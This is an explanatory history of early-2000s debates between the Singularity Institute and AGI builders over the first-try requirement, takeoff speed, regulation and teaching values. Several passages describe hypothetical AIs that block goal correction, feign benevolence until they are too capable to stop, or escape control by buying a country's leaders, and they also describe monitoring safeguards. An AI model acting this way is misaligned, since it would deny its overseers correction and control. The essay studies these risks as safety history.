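# Objections from AGI Builders to the Singularity Institute's First-Try Requirement, 2001 to 2008

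## The first-try requirement and the builders who disputed it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small American non-profit founded in 2000. It set out to create an artificial intelligence that could improve itself past the human level, and to make sure it would be good for people. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, its main writer, was also its only specialist on making the machine benevolent, and he expected to lead the programming once it began. From that year on he argued for the first-try requirement, which held that the first AI to escape human correction must already have sound goals because nobody would get a second attempt.

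Most of the people who disputed the first-try requirement had AI designs of their own. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to reason and learn across most fields as people do, and in the early 2000s few researchers said openly that they were trying to build one. Three who did, Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Peter Voss, disagreed with the Institute. They broadly shared its expectation that machines would one day surpass people, so the dispute was about method. They thought that people should teach values to a young machine, and that builders would learn from experiment what safety requires.

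### Seed AI, hard takeoff and *Creating Friendly AI*

"Seed AI" was the Institute's name for an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described this process as a loop. Once a machine understands its own source code and the reasoning that produced it, it can write a version of itself that is a better designer, which can then write a better version still. He pointed to one crude ancestor, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, some of which rewrote other rules, including the rules that did the rewriting. It had no general intelligence, and many of its rewrites failed to run.

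Much of the dispute depended on how fast the self-improvement loop would run. In a hard takeoff, a machine goes from roughly human ability, or less, to far beyond it within days or hours, which leaves people no time to respond. In a soft takeoff, this takes months or years, so people can still intervene. Either could end in a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Yudkowsky planned for a hard takeoff partly out of caution and partly because he thought it was more likely.

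*Creating Friendly AI*, or CFAI, was the Institute's plan for a seed AI that would stay benevolent. It started as a "small subpaper" to a longer work on AI design. Yudkowsky announced a draft for comment in April 2001 (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001). The draft had taken eight months and had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of that work. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

"Friendly", with a capital, describes behaviour that people would view as benevolent, whatever mechanism produces it. Yudkowsky split the task into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn to get them right) and structure (building an AI that wants to learn). Much of the book is about structure, which he thought was the only part unique to Friendly AI.

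The central proposal concerns how an AI responds when its programmers try to change its goals. Suppose an AI is certain of three supergoals, the top goals that all its other goals serve, and the programmers want to delete one. If the AI blocks the deletion, its future self will pursue all three goals. If it permits the deletion, its future self will pursue only two. The first outcome is better by the AI's current goals, so it blocks the deletion. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about something outside itself, what Friendliness really is. A programmer's correction then counts as evidence, which gives an AI seeking the right answer a reason to accept it.

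Yudkowsky did not think uncertainty was enough by itself, and he illustrated the problem with comic examples. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests, one design refuses to change because changing would mean fewer copies. Another decides its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain so that he is completely satisfied. The design that works remembers having had the wrong goals before, so it accepts a ten-second delay to check first rather than risk obliterating the Midwest by mistake. Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics" for the deepest errors. Under this approach, the AI treats its whole goal system, including the architecture, as the work of fallible people and looks for their mistakes.

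The AI would still have to be taught Friendliness, but Yudkowsky wrote that, with the structure in place, this was essentially the same as teaching it any other skill. In an early lesson, a programmer types that the AI has been "Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, and the AI learns to separate what she typed from what she meant. Later lessons cover her factual mistakes, then the flaws in her moral reasoning. Yudkowsky believed that "programmer error is nearly certain", and held that any argument for the feasibility of Friendly AI must first show that the design could recover from it.

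A year after CFAI, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote an imaginary lesson of this kind in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*. The programmer tells a young AI that it should defer when they disagree, and go on deferring a little longer than seems necessary. If it goes along with programmers who are wrong, someone can probably repair the error later, but if it defies programmers who are right, the error may be permanent. But the AI works out for itself that if the programmers start contradicting their own earlier advice about how to recognise mistakes, just to win its agreement, they are more likely to be the ones in the wrong. Yudkowsky added that a team having such an advanced conversation would be badly behind on its safety work.

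In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that CFAI was meant to answer how to ensure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are", and complained that readers thought the question was how to stop AIs from turning on people. A young AI would temporarily rely on its programmers' ethics, then reason backward from their judgements to whatever in human nature gives rise to moral judgement, and ground its own morality there.

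### The requirement in five premises

The Institute did not set out the requirement as a numbered argument. What follows is a reconstruction from its texts of the period.

1. A self-improving AI may pass beyond human control quickly.
2. After that point nobody can correct its goals.
3. Good behaviour before that point does not show what the AI will do afterwards.
4. Benevolent goals do not arise by default.
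5. So an adequate theory of how to give an AI benevolent goals must come before the attempt.

CFAI gives its own version of the first-try requirement in a table that contrasts two kinds of caution. Yudkowsky explained the contrast with a toll bridge: someone cautiously estimating revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while someone cautiously engineering the bridge assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious futurist assumes that someone can always pull the plug on the first version of an AI, while the engineer's rule is "Get it right the first time". Yudkowsky glossed this rule as "Zero nonrecoverable errors necessary in first version to reach transhumanity", meaning abilities beyond the human. Because the rule excludes only nonrecoverable errors, it allows any number of mistakes that the machine or its makers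 can still fix.

Premise 1 rests on more than the forecast of a hard takeoff. According to Yudkowsky, when a takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI rewrites its own code, regardless of how much Friendliness has been built into it. A project might therefore cross the threshold with its safety work unfinished. For this case he proposed a simple alarm. Programmers would count the system's self-improvements and approve them as they went. If a system that normally makes 1,000 a day accumulated 50,000 without review, it would stop improving and call the programmers, and at 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. The program would check the count at every improvement, since "a lot can happen in an hour". He recommended the device for every self-improving system but considered it a stopgap. A moderately mature AI might not comply with the halt unless its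 own goals gave it a reason to.

Premise 2 draws on the arithmetic of the three supergoals. An AI that is certain of bad goals will protect them, and it will succeed if it is far more capable than its makers. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," Yudkowsky wrote, and he concluded that building layers of safeguards against a hostile machine was misdirected effort. He thought an unFriendly AI of more than human ability would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if its makers kept it in a basement with no internet connection and one text terminal. CFAI contains little argument for this claim. Yudkowsky said it belonged to the general theory of the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and asked readers to accept it for the time being.

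Yudkowsky supported premise 3 with a scenario in which an AI's goals go wrong when it already has humanlike general intelligence and can reason about people. He expected the AI to realise that it and its programmers were now at odds, and that its best course was to feign Friendliness until it reached superintelligence. This would be a silent failure, a fault in the goals that produces no visible sign until the AI is too capable to correct. His countermeasure was a "flight recorder", a complete and tamper-proof log of every input, from which investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past instant and find when the intention to hide first appeared. The AI would then have to fool all future inspection tools as well as the present ones. He doubted that any but the richest projects could afford a flight recorder, and he did not expect the Institute to be able to at the start. The cheaper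 substitute was to have the AI log its own thoughts in readable form, which helps only if the wish to hide shows up in the log before the hiding begins.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, gave a second argument for the premise that does not depend on the AI deceiving anyone. Any set of training examples fits many different rules for sorting things into good and bad. An AI can sort every example as its teachers would while using a rule they never considered, and the difference will appear only when it meets things unlike the examples. This is the stronger of the two arguments because it applies even to an AI that is honest or too simple to form a plan.

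Yudkowsky relied on evolutionary biology for premise 4. He argued that human kindness and spite are complex adaptations that natural selection took millions of years to build, and that neither will appear in source code by itself. He used this argument against the resentful, rebellious robots of films, which would need human instincts that nobody had put in, at least as often as against the hope that kindness would emerge unaided. In his view, a machine would by default be neither kind nor cruel and would pursue whatever goals it happened to have. He thought Lenat had run a real, if tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko, because it had "not one single design feature" to guide a takeoff. The Manhattan Project's physicists had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk at all.

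Yudkowsky concluded that whatever anyone means to do about Friendliness "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached". By the summer of 2002 he was stating this more severely. He wrote that a seed AI might last forever, or make a choice whose effects did, and advised, "If you can't build something eternal and optimal, don't build something eternal."

Premises 1 to 4 each rule out a way of managing without a theory. If the takeoff is slow, people can watch for faults and repair them. If an AI's conduct in the laboratory reliably predicts its later conduct, testing is enough. If benevolence comes with intelligence, a theory adds nothing. But premise 5 follows only if people can also work out an adequate theory before they have a machine to study. In CFAI, Yudkowsky tried to show that this was possible by doing it.

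### How the standard rose after 2002

The standard for "adequate" changed over time. In 2001 it was high but within reach. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be blatantly more trustworthy than any human before anyone launched it, but he allowed that in an imperfect world people might launch one that fell short. The test was whether the extra risk of launching today instead of tomorrow was small compared with the risk that nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unFriendly AI would destroy humanity in the meantime. Because the design corrected itself, he thought an almost skeletal version could conceivably fill itself in correctly during the takeoff. Companies could do less than the Institute, by building structural features one step ahead of need and including the tenth of the content that provided nine-tenths of the benefit.

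He also expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth of the programming hours that the rest of the AI would take. Delay had a disadvantage, since growing computer power made AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. He was not asking for proofs. The glossary of CFAI includes a "Law of Pragmatism", according to which any form of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

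Yudkowsky was still confident in June 2002, when he said he was "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to recognise any fault he could imagine in it. He had held that view for two years, which he considered fairly long by his own standards.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recounts that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He writes that even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI, he had kept constructing careful arguments for tolerating the risk of proceeding without full knowledge. He now saw that this risk would have killed him. He says he should have followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In practice he had to admit that he was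 not ready to write code, which was damaging in a field that gave little credit for anything else.

This memoir deserves some caution because Yudkowsky wrote it six years after the event and was using his younger self as a cautionary example. The texts of 2001 and 2002 do support its first half, since they contain both the comparative test and the talk of acceptable risk. His later correspondence supports the second half. In June 2006 Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in CFAI. Yudkowsky answered that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a passage that rederived a standard result about the value of information. He said that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held.

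The requirement thus remained in place after the Institute's book-length attempt to meet it had failed. In 2001, a builder who accepted the argument could have started work using a design from CFAI, and the Institute hoped to employ someone to help outside projects do so. Accepting the argument in 2006 would have meant stopping work and waiting. The dispute soon expanded to include whether anything short of proof would be enough.

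### The builders and the mailing lists

Goertzel began as an admirer. He was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, and the author of *The Structure of Intelligence*, and his endorsement, "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", appears at the front of CFAI. He and his team later built Novamente, which they intended to grow into a general intelligence. In a 2002 essay he argued for instilling values in such a system through experience and teaching. Of the three, he had the most at stake in premise 5, because he was building a program that the premise implied he should leave unfinished.

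Voss's company, Adaptive AI, was developing a general-purpose learning system. He had written on machine ethics before the dispute, and the reading list in CFAI includes his essay "Ethics for Transhumans", a criticism of another author's proposals on the subject.

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had a design and a book but no system under construction. He proposed a machine that learns by reinforcement to bring about human happiness. He also wanted the public to monitor the people who taught young AIs, and those teachers to pass the kind of screening that applies to people who control major weapons. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was looking for a method that would give the same result whoever the teachers were.

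Most of the argument took place on two mailing lists. Yudkowsky's list, SL4, was for people who already took superhuman intelligence seriously, while Goertzel's AGI list drew people interested in building AGI. Membership overlapped, and some messages went to both lists. Hibbard had attacked the Institute's guidelines for trying to control an AI's thoughts, arguing that safety lay in its values. On 14 May 2003, Durant Schoon, a participant who sided with the Institute, replied on both lists. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Schoon (2003) argued that values are safer in a machine that understands where they come from and can work them out again if something corrupts them. He endorsed Yudkowsky's position that people who cannot ensure this should not try to build a mind, and noted that Goertzel and Voss had publicly disagreed with it.

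In a footnote he suggested that this last disagreement might be the list's familiar one about "when" to devote effort to Friendliness, "not 'if'". He wrote that the members had discussed it exhaustively, and that it depended on how cautious a person wanted to be and how seriously they took the chance of a danger arising too quickly for people to correct.

The remark describes Goertzel fairly, since he never denied that an AGI's values would matter enormously. It fits Hibbard less well, because his complaint in that same exchange was about where safety belongs in the machine, and no change of timetable would have resolved it. Schoon was right that speed was a real point of division. The builders mostly accepted premise 2, that nobody would be able to correct a superintelligence against its will, and objected to the premises before and after it.

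| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Control may be lost quickly | Whether there would be time to correct mistakes |
| 2. No correction afterwards | Mostly granted; it bears on whether there would be time to correct mistakes |
| 3. Early good behaviour proves little | Teaching values to a young machine; Human happiness as the machine's reward; Whether values would survive self-modification, and the demand for proof |
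| 4. No benevolence by default | Human happiness as the machine's reward; Whether a well-designed general intelligence would need a separate safety theory |
| 5. Theory before the attempt | Whether builders could learn what they needed along the way; Whether values would survive self-modification, and the demand for proof; Whether waiting for a theory was the greater danger |

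## Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

On 23 May 2003, two weeks into an argument about Hibbard's criticisms of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about speed. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered Goertzel's message three days later in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. According to Goertzel, some people on the list thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, in which someone would have a radical insight into AI design and the resulting system would improve itself along a favourable path. Others expected a soft takeoff, which would leave time for government regulation and careful peer review.

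Goertzel thought that a soft takeoff would allow many obvious safeguards, which Hibbard was exploring, and that much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He himself projected something in between, a "semi-hard takeoff", which he said "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

### Hard and semi-hard takeoff

In CFAI, Yudkowsky planned for a hard takeoff that would reach superintelligence in "weeks or hours". Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described him as expecting AI to go from near-human to superhuman intelligence in hours or minutes.

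Two of Yudkowsky's other planning assumptions matter as much as the number of hours. He told engineers not to assume that the AI would need human help or real-world experience while it changed itself, or that it would be close to human intelligence at the start. A self-modifying program without general intelligence might begin an open-ended build-up, in which case no recognisably intelligent machine would appear beforehand as a warning.

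He also argued that slow progress towards the first AI would make the later takeoff more abrupt, because the longer people take to develop AI, the more computing power they will have when they succeed. With that extra computing power, a takeoff could start while the AI was still relatively unintelligent, and it would run faster once it started.

CFAI includes another way to gain time besides the alarm that counts self-improvements. Programmers whose work on Friendliness was unfinished would ask the AI to hold off while they caught up. Yudkowsky called this a "controlled ascent" and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during one. It could last only until the AI understood its programmers well enough to anticipate anything they might tell it. It also required an AI that already shared their aims, so it could help a team whose AI was unfinished but cooperative, but not a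 team that had given its AI the wrong goals.

Goertzel did not define "semi-hard" in the passage that Hibbard quoted. He gave a definition eleven years later in *Semihard Takeoff* (Goertzel, 2014), so it is only a rough guide to what he meant in 2003. He described an AGI that takes a few years to go from slightly below human intelligence to far above it, with various people and institutions involved along the way. He thought a five-minute takeoff was unlikely, partly because someone watching the machine would probably notice if it ordered a lot of hardware or used the network in unusual ways.

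But Goertzel did not think the extra years would let people stop the takeoff. In his example, an AGI makes a fortune trading futures and buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan. The country becomes its stronghold, grows rich and arms itself, but attacks nobody. Other governments are unwilling to risk a world war over a peaceful, prosperous country, so the AGI keeps improving itself. Goertzel thought that only a worldwide dictatorship opposed to AI, or a war that destroyed modern society, could prevent this kind of takeoff. He did not want to prevent it. He expected AGIs far more capable than humans to do more good than harm on average, and he worried more about selfish people using roughly human-level AGIs against other people.

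The Azerbaijan example matters for premise 1, which is about losing control quickly. People could also lose control slowly, by coming to depend on a machine that they could have switched off a year earlier. The Institute's argument would apply equally well to a slow loss of control, provided that nobody acted in the meantime. A slower takeoff gives people more chances to find a fault, but they also need the will and the means to act on it.

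### Why Hibbard expected decades

Hibbard agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very quickly to very high levels, which he called the singularity. But he expected a long soft takeoff first. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the singularity would come years or decades after them. He cited Donald Norman, a writer on technology and design, who said that people tend to overestimate the short-term progress of technology and underestimate its long-term effects.

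Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines were far off because of the grounding problem. A program can store the word "horse" and a hundred facts about horses, all expressed in other words, without anything that connects them to an actual animal. He held that a machine cannot reason intelligently about horses until it has linked the word to their sight, sound, smell and touch. He thought reasoning and planning likewise had to grow out of learning. In his view, no research at the time was making real progress on this problem, and a solution would need much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

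He gave two reasons for expecting a long interval after that. Difficult technical problems would probably remain even after machines showed the first signs of intelligence. Machines would also need a great deal of experience. Using intelligence well, which he said "we might call … wisdom", takes many fine value judgements that come only from experience and that humans need decades to acquire. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but it might also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

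These reasons are not equally relevant to premise 1. The grounding problem concerns when the first intelligent machine will arrive, while the premise is about what happens afterwards. If Yudkowsky was right about hardware, a solution that has to wait for much faster computers makes a sudden takeoff more likely. The argument from experience is more relevant because some lessons can be learned only as fast as events happen. The Alignment Forum's *ai takeoff*, an entry on a website for AI safety research, lists the need for real-world feedback in real time as one possible cause of a soft takeoff.

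Still, Hibbard's argument shows at most that a machine will take a long time to become wise. A machine could learn to resist correction well before that, since copying itself to other computers or deceiving an inspector takes much less maturity than judging what is good for people. The Institute worried most about a machine that could resist correction while it was still immature.

Hibbard also doubted that anyone could keep the first intelligent machines secret for long. He expected them to come from a wealthy, open society such as the United States, where whistle-blowers are common and exciting news tends to get out. He added that a machine built to his design, or to the Institute's, would bring about the singularity openly, but this is reassuring only if the machine's builders have succeeded in making it safe.

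### The case for democratic regulation

Hibbard wanted governments to use the years he expected. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a message of 9 May, Hibbard (2003) made four points against the Institute. The first was that it had failed to recognise the importance of politics in creating safe AI. The other three concern undefined terms in its guidelines and its model of intelligence, and they lead towards his own proposal for what a machine should value.

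Hibbard's argument begins with who would own the most powerful AIs. Individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But wealthy organisations would get hold of those ideas by reading published work, hiring the researchers or buying the results. Governments might seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, which individual researchers would not have. The computers' owners would choose the AIs' values, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power.

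Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules like those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He admitted that regulation might fail, but thought unsafe AI was almost certain without it.

He was attacking a section of CFAI in which Yudkowsky had argued against regulation. Yudkowsky expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", because a committee would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to it. Every compulsory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, and he thought such features appealed to people because they imagined a machine that wanted to rebel.

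He argued that even a correct theory would be hard to put into law. Good programmers write modular code, meaning code in separable parts, but if a law required it, programmers who did not grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular. Likewise, he did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let courts check compliance objectively. He thought a review board could do some good if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects.

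This trust is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that growing computing power makes AI easier to build but does not make Friendliness easier. He wrote that with enough computing power, any good hacker might manage to build an AI. The link between being ahead and being competent would therefore weaken over time, and he had no strong substitute for it. He relied on informal pressure and on persuading other projects to adopt the Institute's theory.

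### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the critique on 10 May in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He then listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics and said he disagreed with all of them. Hibbard (2003) responded to each assumption in the same thread the next day.

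| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Understanding the long-term effects of behaviour is a key property of intelligence. |
| 2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI. | Power depends on computing resources and on efficient algorithms. Important algorithms have never stayed secret for long, and powerful organisations will have the essential ones. |
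| 3. There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. | He asked where this came from. His book was very clear about the training of young AIs and the issues in how AIs would evolve. |
| 4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
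| 5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. Regulating AI will not be simple, but without it AIs will be unsafe. |
| 6. Designs contain choices that officials can understand and that affect who benefits, and public control of those choices is worth more than the builders' greater competence. | Some organisations will want AIs whose values make a large social difference. An AI that maximises profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one that seeks military victory may kill many people. |

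Hibbard's answers correct some exaggerations in Yudkowsky's description but leave much of it unrefuted. He accepted most of the second assumption. His nuclear comparison, which addresses the fifth, shows that governments do regulate dangerous and complicated machinery, but nuclear inspectors rely on physics that was well understood before inspections began. Yudkowsky complained that nobody yet had an equivalent understanding of AI. He wrote that he himself could not produce guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch.

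The third assumption mattered most for premise 1, but Hibbard's answer to it, about training young AIs carefully, did not address speed and is compatible with either kind of takeoff. He addressed speed on 26 May, in a reply to Goertzel, when he predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Hibbard did not expect a hard takeoff soon after the first intelligent machines, but wrong to suggest that he expected no rapid rise at all.

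Both men concluded that they had different models of AI, and they were often discussing different machines. Hibbard was thinking of a huge system, owned by a corporation or a government, that works as its owners intend and serves them at the public's expense. He thought the dangerous AIs would be "the ones capable of developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people". Yudkowsky was thinking of a program that improves itself beyond its makers' control, and he referred Hibbard to the third part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), his paper on the design of general intelligence. He wrote that programs that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves were "not the kind of AI I worry about". He might dismiss a matter as "ordinary politics" if officials could understand the relevant choices and voters disagreed about the results.

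Setting those programs aside made Hibbard's proposals seem irrelevant, but it did not refute them. A society might need rules for slow, powerful, profit-seeking AIs whether or not a fast one ever appeared. Hibbard also expected the slow machines to lead eventually to the singularity, so he thought their owners' values would shape it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a selfish builder would get. Hibbard thought that an AI built for profit might enrich its owner. Yudkowsky thought that anyone trying to build such a goal system had not mastered what was needed to avoid destroying the world, so people fighting over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". If he was right, even the greediest company had a strong reason to be careful, and the difficulty was getting it to see the danger. Regulation has a clearer purpose if Hibbard was right, because the company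 might understand the situation and go ahead anyway. A company that misjudges a danger may need restraining too.

### Hibbard's draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May, admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and tried to propose such a regulation.

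Hibbard's rule covered any artifact that learns (its responses to inputs change over time) and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. It required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, meaning what it is rewarded for. Another algorithm, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be about 10^15, which would exclude most ordinary computing but include anything much more intelligent than a person. Exemptions could be sought for harmless learning systems above the limit.

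Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above the limit, in a programme like the Manhattan Project, with competing designs and outside review. Any chip faster than roughly 10^11 or 10^12 operations per second would either go only to inspected computing centres or contain a device that stopped it working if too many were joined together without a certificate. Police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many people and some of them would fall out. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and convinced them that the design complied. Treaties would extend the controls abroad.

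This answered the challenge, since the rule is short, sets a measurable threshold, and names a feature that inspectors could look for. It fits a soft takeoff well because large installations need a lot of equipment and many employees, which makes them hard to hide.

Hibbard's hardware limit is poorly suited to a hard takeoff, as one of his own "wild cards" shows. He imagined Novamente, Goertzel's system, reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit, so the rule would not apply to it. A hardware limit also leaves out the other factor in Yudkowsky's account, how well an AI rewrites its own code. Hibbard replied that no plan can cover every contingency and that governments would have to adapt, but they can do so only if they have time.

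He acknowledged that regulation would come too late if the singularity arrived before the public and the government could act. He thought they would act if they had time, because films and novels had prepared people to fear AI. But he did not expect serious political pressure until machines started to surprise people with their intelligence. His plan therefore needed a period when machines were impressive enough to alarm voters but still weak enough for a government to control.

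Yudkowsky thought the reward that Hibbard wanted to make compulsory was itself lethal, so successfully enforcing the rule would cause the disaster. Yudkowsky (2003) also doubted the legislators who would pass it, writing on 29 May that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Samantha Atkins (2003), another member of the SL4 list, had already dismissed Hibbard's faith in the public, which Atkins described as mostly believing in demons and unable to find Iraq on a map. Hibbard later said that this contempt for ordinary people reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

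The two sides also disagreed about whom to tell. Hibbard wanted the public informed and in charge. In CFAI, Yudkowsky had feared that news of a takeoff in progress might start a global panic. He wanted a project in that position to call the Institute's adviser on Friendliness, and the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. Such secrecy would remove the public oversight that Hibbard's plan depended on.

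Three years later, Hibbard (2006) was still pressing the point, asking in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? The same day, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that a forthcoming conference had no speaker in favour of regulation.

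CFAI had come close to answering the first question. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single seed AI with, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He hoped that a Friendly one would use this power to see humanity safely through the transition. If the Institute's AI came first, the Institute would need no law to enforce its design. Hibbard's question has more force if another project came first, because the Institute could then rely only on having persuaded that project beforehand.

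### Safe machines checking their successors

Even in a slow takeoff, machines would eventually design other machines that no human inspector could understand. Hibbard considered this problem in his message of 26 May. He accepted that nobody could trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but he believed people could predict in general that it would try to satisfy its reinforcement values. He would therefore trust an AI designed by another safe AI that had human happiness as its reward. The designer might also have an independently designed safe AI check its work if it decided that this would make people happier. Hibbard gave the same answer to the worry that regulation would limit machines to what regulators could understand. "Once we have safe AIs," he wrote, people could trust them to design more intelligent ones and to verify the safety of one another's designs.

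The plan works like a proof by induction. People first establish that one machine is safe. If every safe machine builds a safe successor, then every later machine is safe too, however far it exceeds human understanding, so human inspectors have to judge only the first. Hibbard expected the later steps to hold because a machine that wants people to be happy would want its successor to make them happy. His only argument that the first machine would be safe was his case for the reward and for careful inspection.

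The plan therefore moves the first-try problem to an earlier machine. This could be a substantial gain, because the Institute's rule forbade only errors that nobody could repair, and people could repair a great many errors in a machine of modest ability. They could switch it off, change its reward and start again. In a soft takeoff, they might do this several times before letting any machine design another.

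The gain disappears if the first machine has a fault that does not show while it is weak. Yudkowsky raised this possibility against the draft regulation. In a passage quoted in Hibbard's reply of 30 May (Hibbard 2003), he wrote that a reward based on faces and voices would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to satisfy it in ways its makers never intended, or calculated that it could not yet win a fight. He called the result "a nice, invisible, silent kill". Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent machine would work out what makes people happy in the long run and act on that. If he was wrong, the first machine would pass inspection and then, correctly by its own standards, build a more capable successor with the same goal.

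A second machine that checked each design would catch some faults, but not a flaw it shared with the designer. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous mistake. Over a hundred generations, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If an independent checker catches nine mistakes out of ten, that chance falls to about 10%. But the checker would not be fully independent under Hibbard's draft regulation, which would have given every powerful learning machine the same initial reward. A flaw in that reward would be present in both machines, so the checker would judge the new design by a faulty standard and approve it.

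Regulators could reduce this danger by having humans, or machines with different values, examine the first design. Using machines with different values would break Hibbard's own rule, and he distrusted any AI whose values were not grounded in human welfare. The inspectors would therefore have to be human, and they would face the question in premise 3 of how well they can predict what a machine will do later from its good behaviour under supervision.

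## Teaching values to a young machine

The way a machine acquires its values may affect how long it behaves well after supervision ends. Goertzel thought builders could make lasting good behaviour more likely by wiring in a few very general values from the start, then teaching the machine the rest through experience. *Thoughts on AI Morality* (Goertzel, 2002) set out this plan in May 2002 and grew out of discussions on the SL4 list and in person with Yudkowsky and Voss. Yudkowsky had already asked Goertzel for an account of Novamente's goals. In March, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) had instead offered a rough passage on Friendly AI from the book Goertzel's team was writing.

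### Basic values, derived values and the dual network

In Goertzel's scheme, basic values are very general, and derived values are the particular rules that a mind or a culture draws from them. Nearly all people value human life, for example, but they disagree about whether it follows that abortion is wrong. They also disagree about capital punishment, which most Americans accepted when he was writing but many other nations considered barbaric.

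Goertzel reasoned that if cultures that share a biology differ this much, nobody should expect a machine built on other principles to arrive at modern Western morality by itself. Here he agreed with the Institute's premise 4, that benevolent goals do not arise by default.

He also noticed that a basic value for one species may be a derived value for another. Humans value human life directly and other life much less. For a machine whose basic value was life in general, human life would be a special case, with roughly the standing that cows have in human ethics. This is awkward because elsewhere in the essay he hoped to avoid a world full of AGIs that feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep.

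The dual network was Goertzel's theory of how minds are organised, which he had developed in three books during the 1990s. In this theory, concepts form a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones higher up, and other links run across it. Control roughly follows the hierarchy, so the part of a mind that deals with animals in general has a good deal of control over the parts that deal with dogs and horses. Goertzel thought that complex systems tend to settle into this arrangement wherever they start, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would eventually rearrange its values to match.

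Goertzel objected to CFAI on this basis. As he described it, Yudkowsky put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top of the system and made everything else serve it, including broad aims such as creating new ideas. Goertzel thought this order was backwards. He expected self-modification to cause "a total upheaval of the value hierarchy", after which nobody could predict what the machine would value. He added that a special concern for humans would be unnatural to a mind very unlike theirs. He preferred to start with less ideal values in an arrangement that might last. But he acknowledged that the dual network was only a hypothesis, so he had not refuted CFAI.

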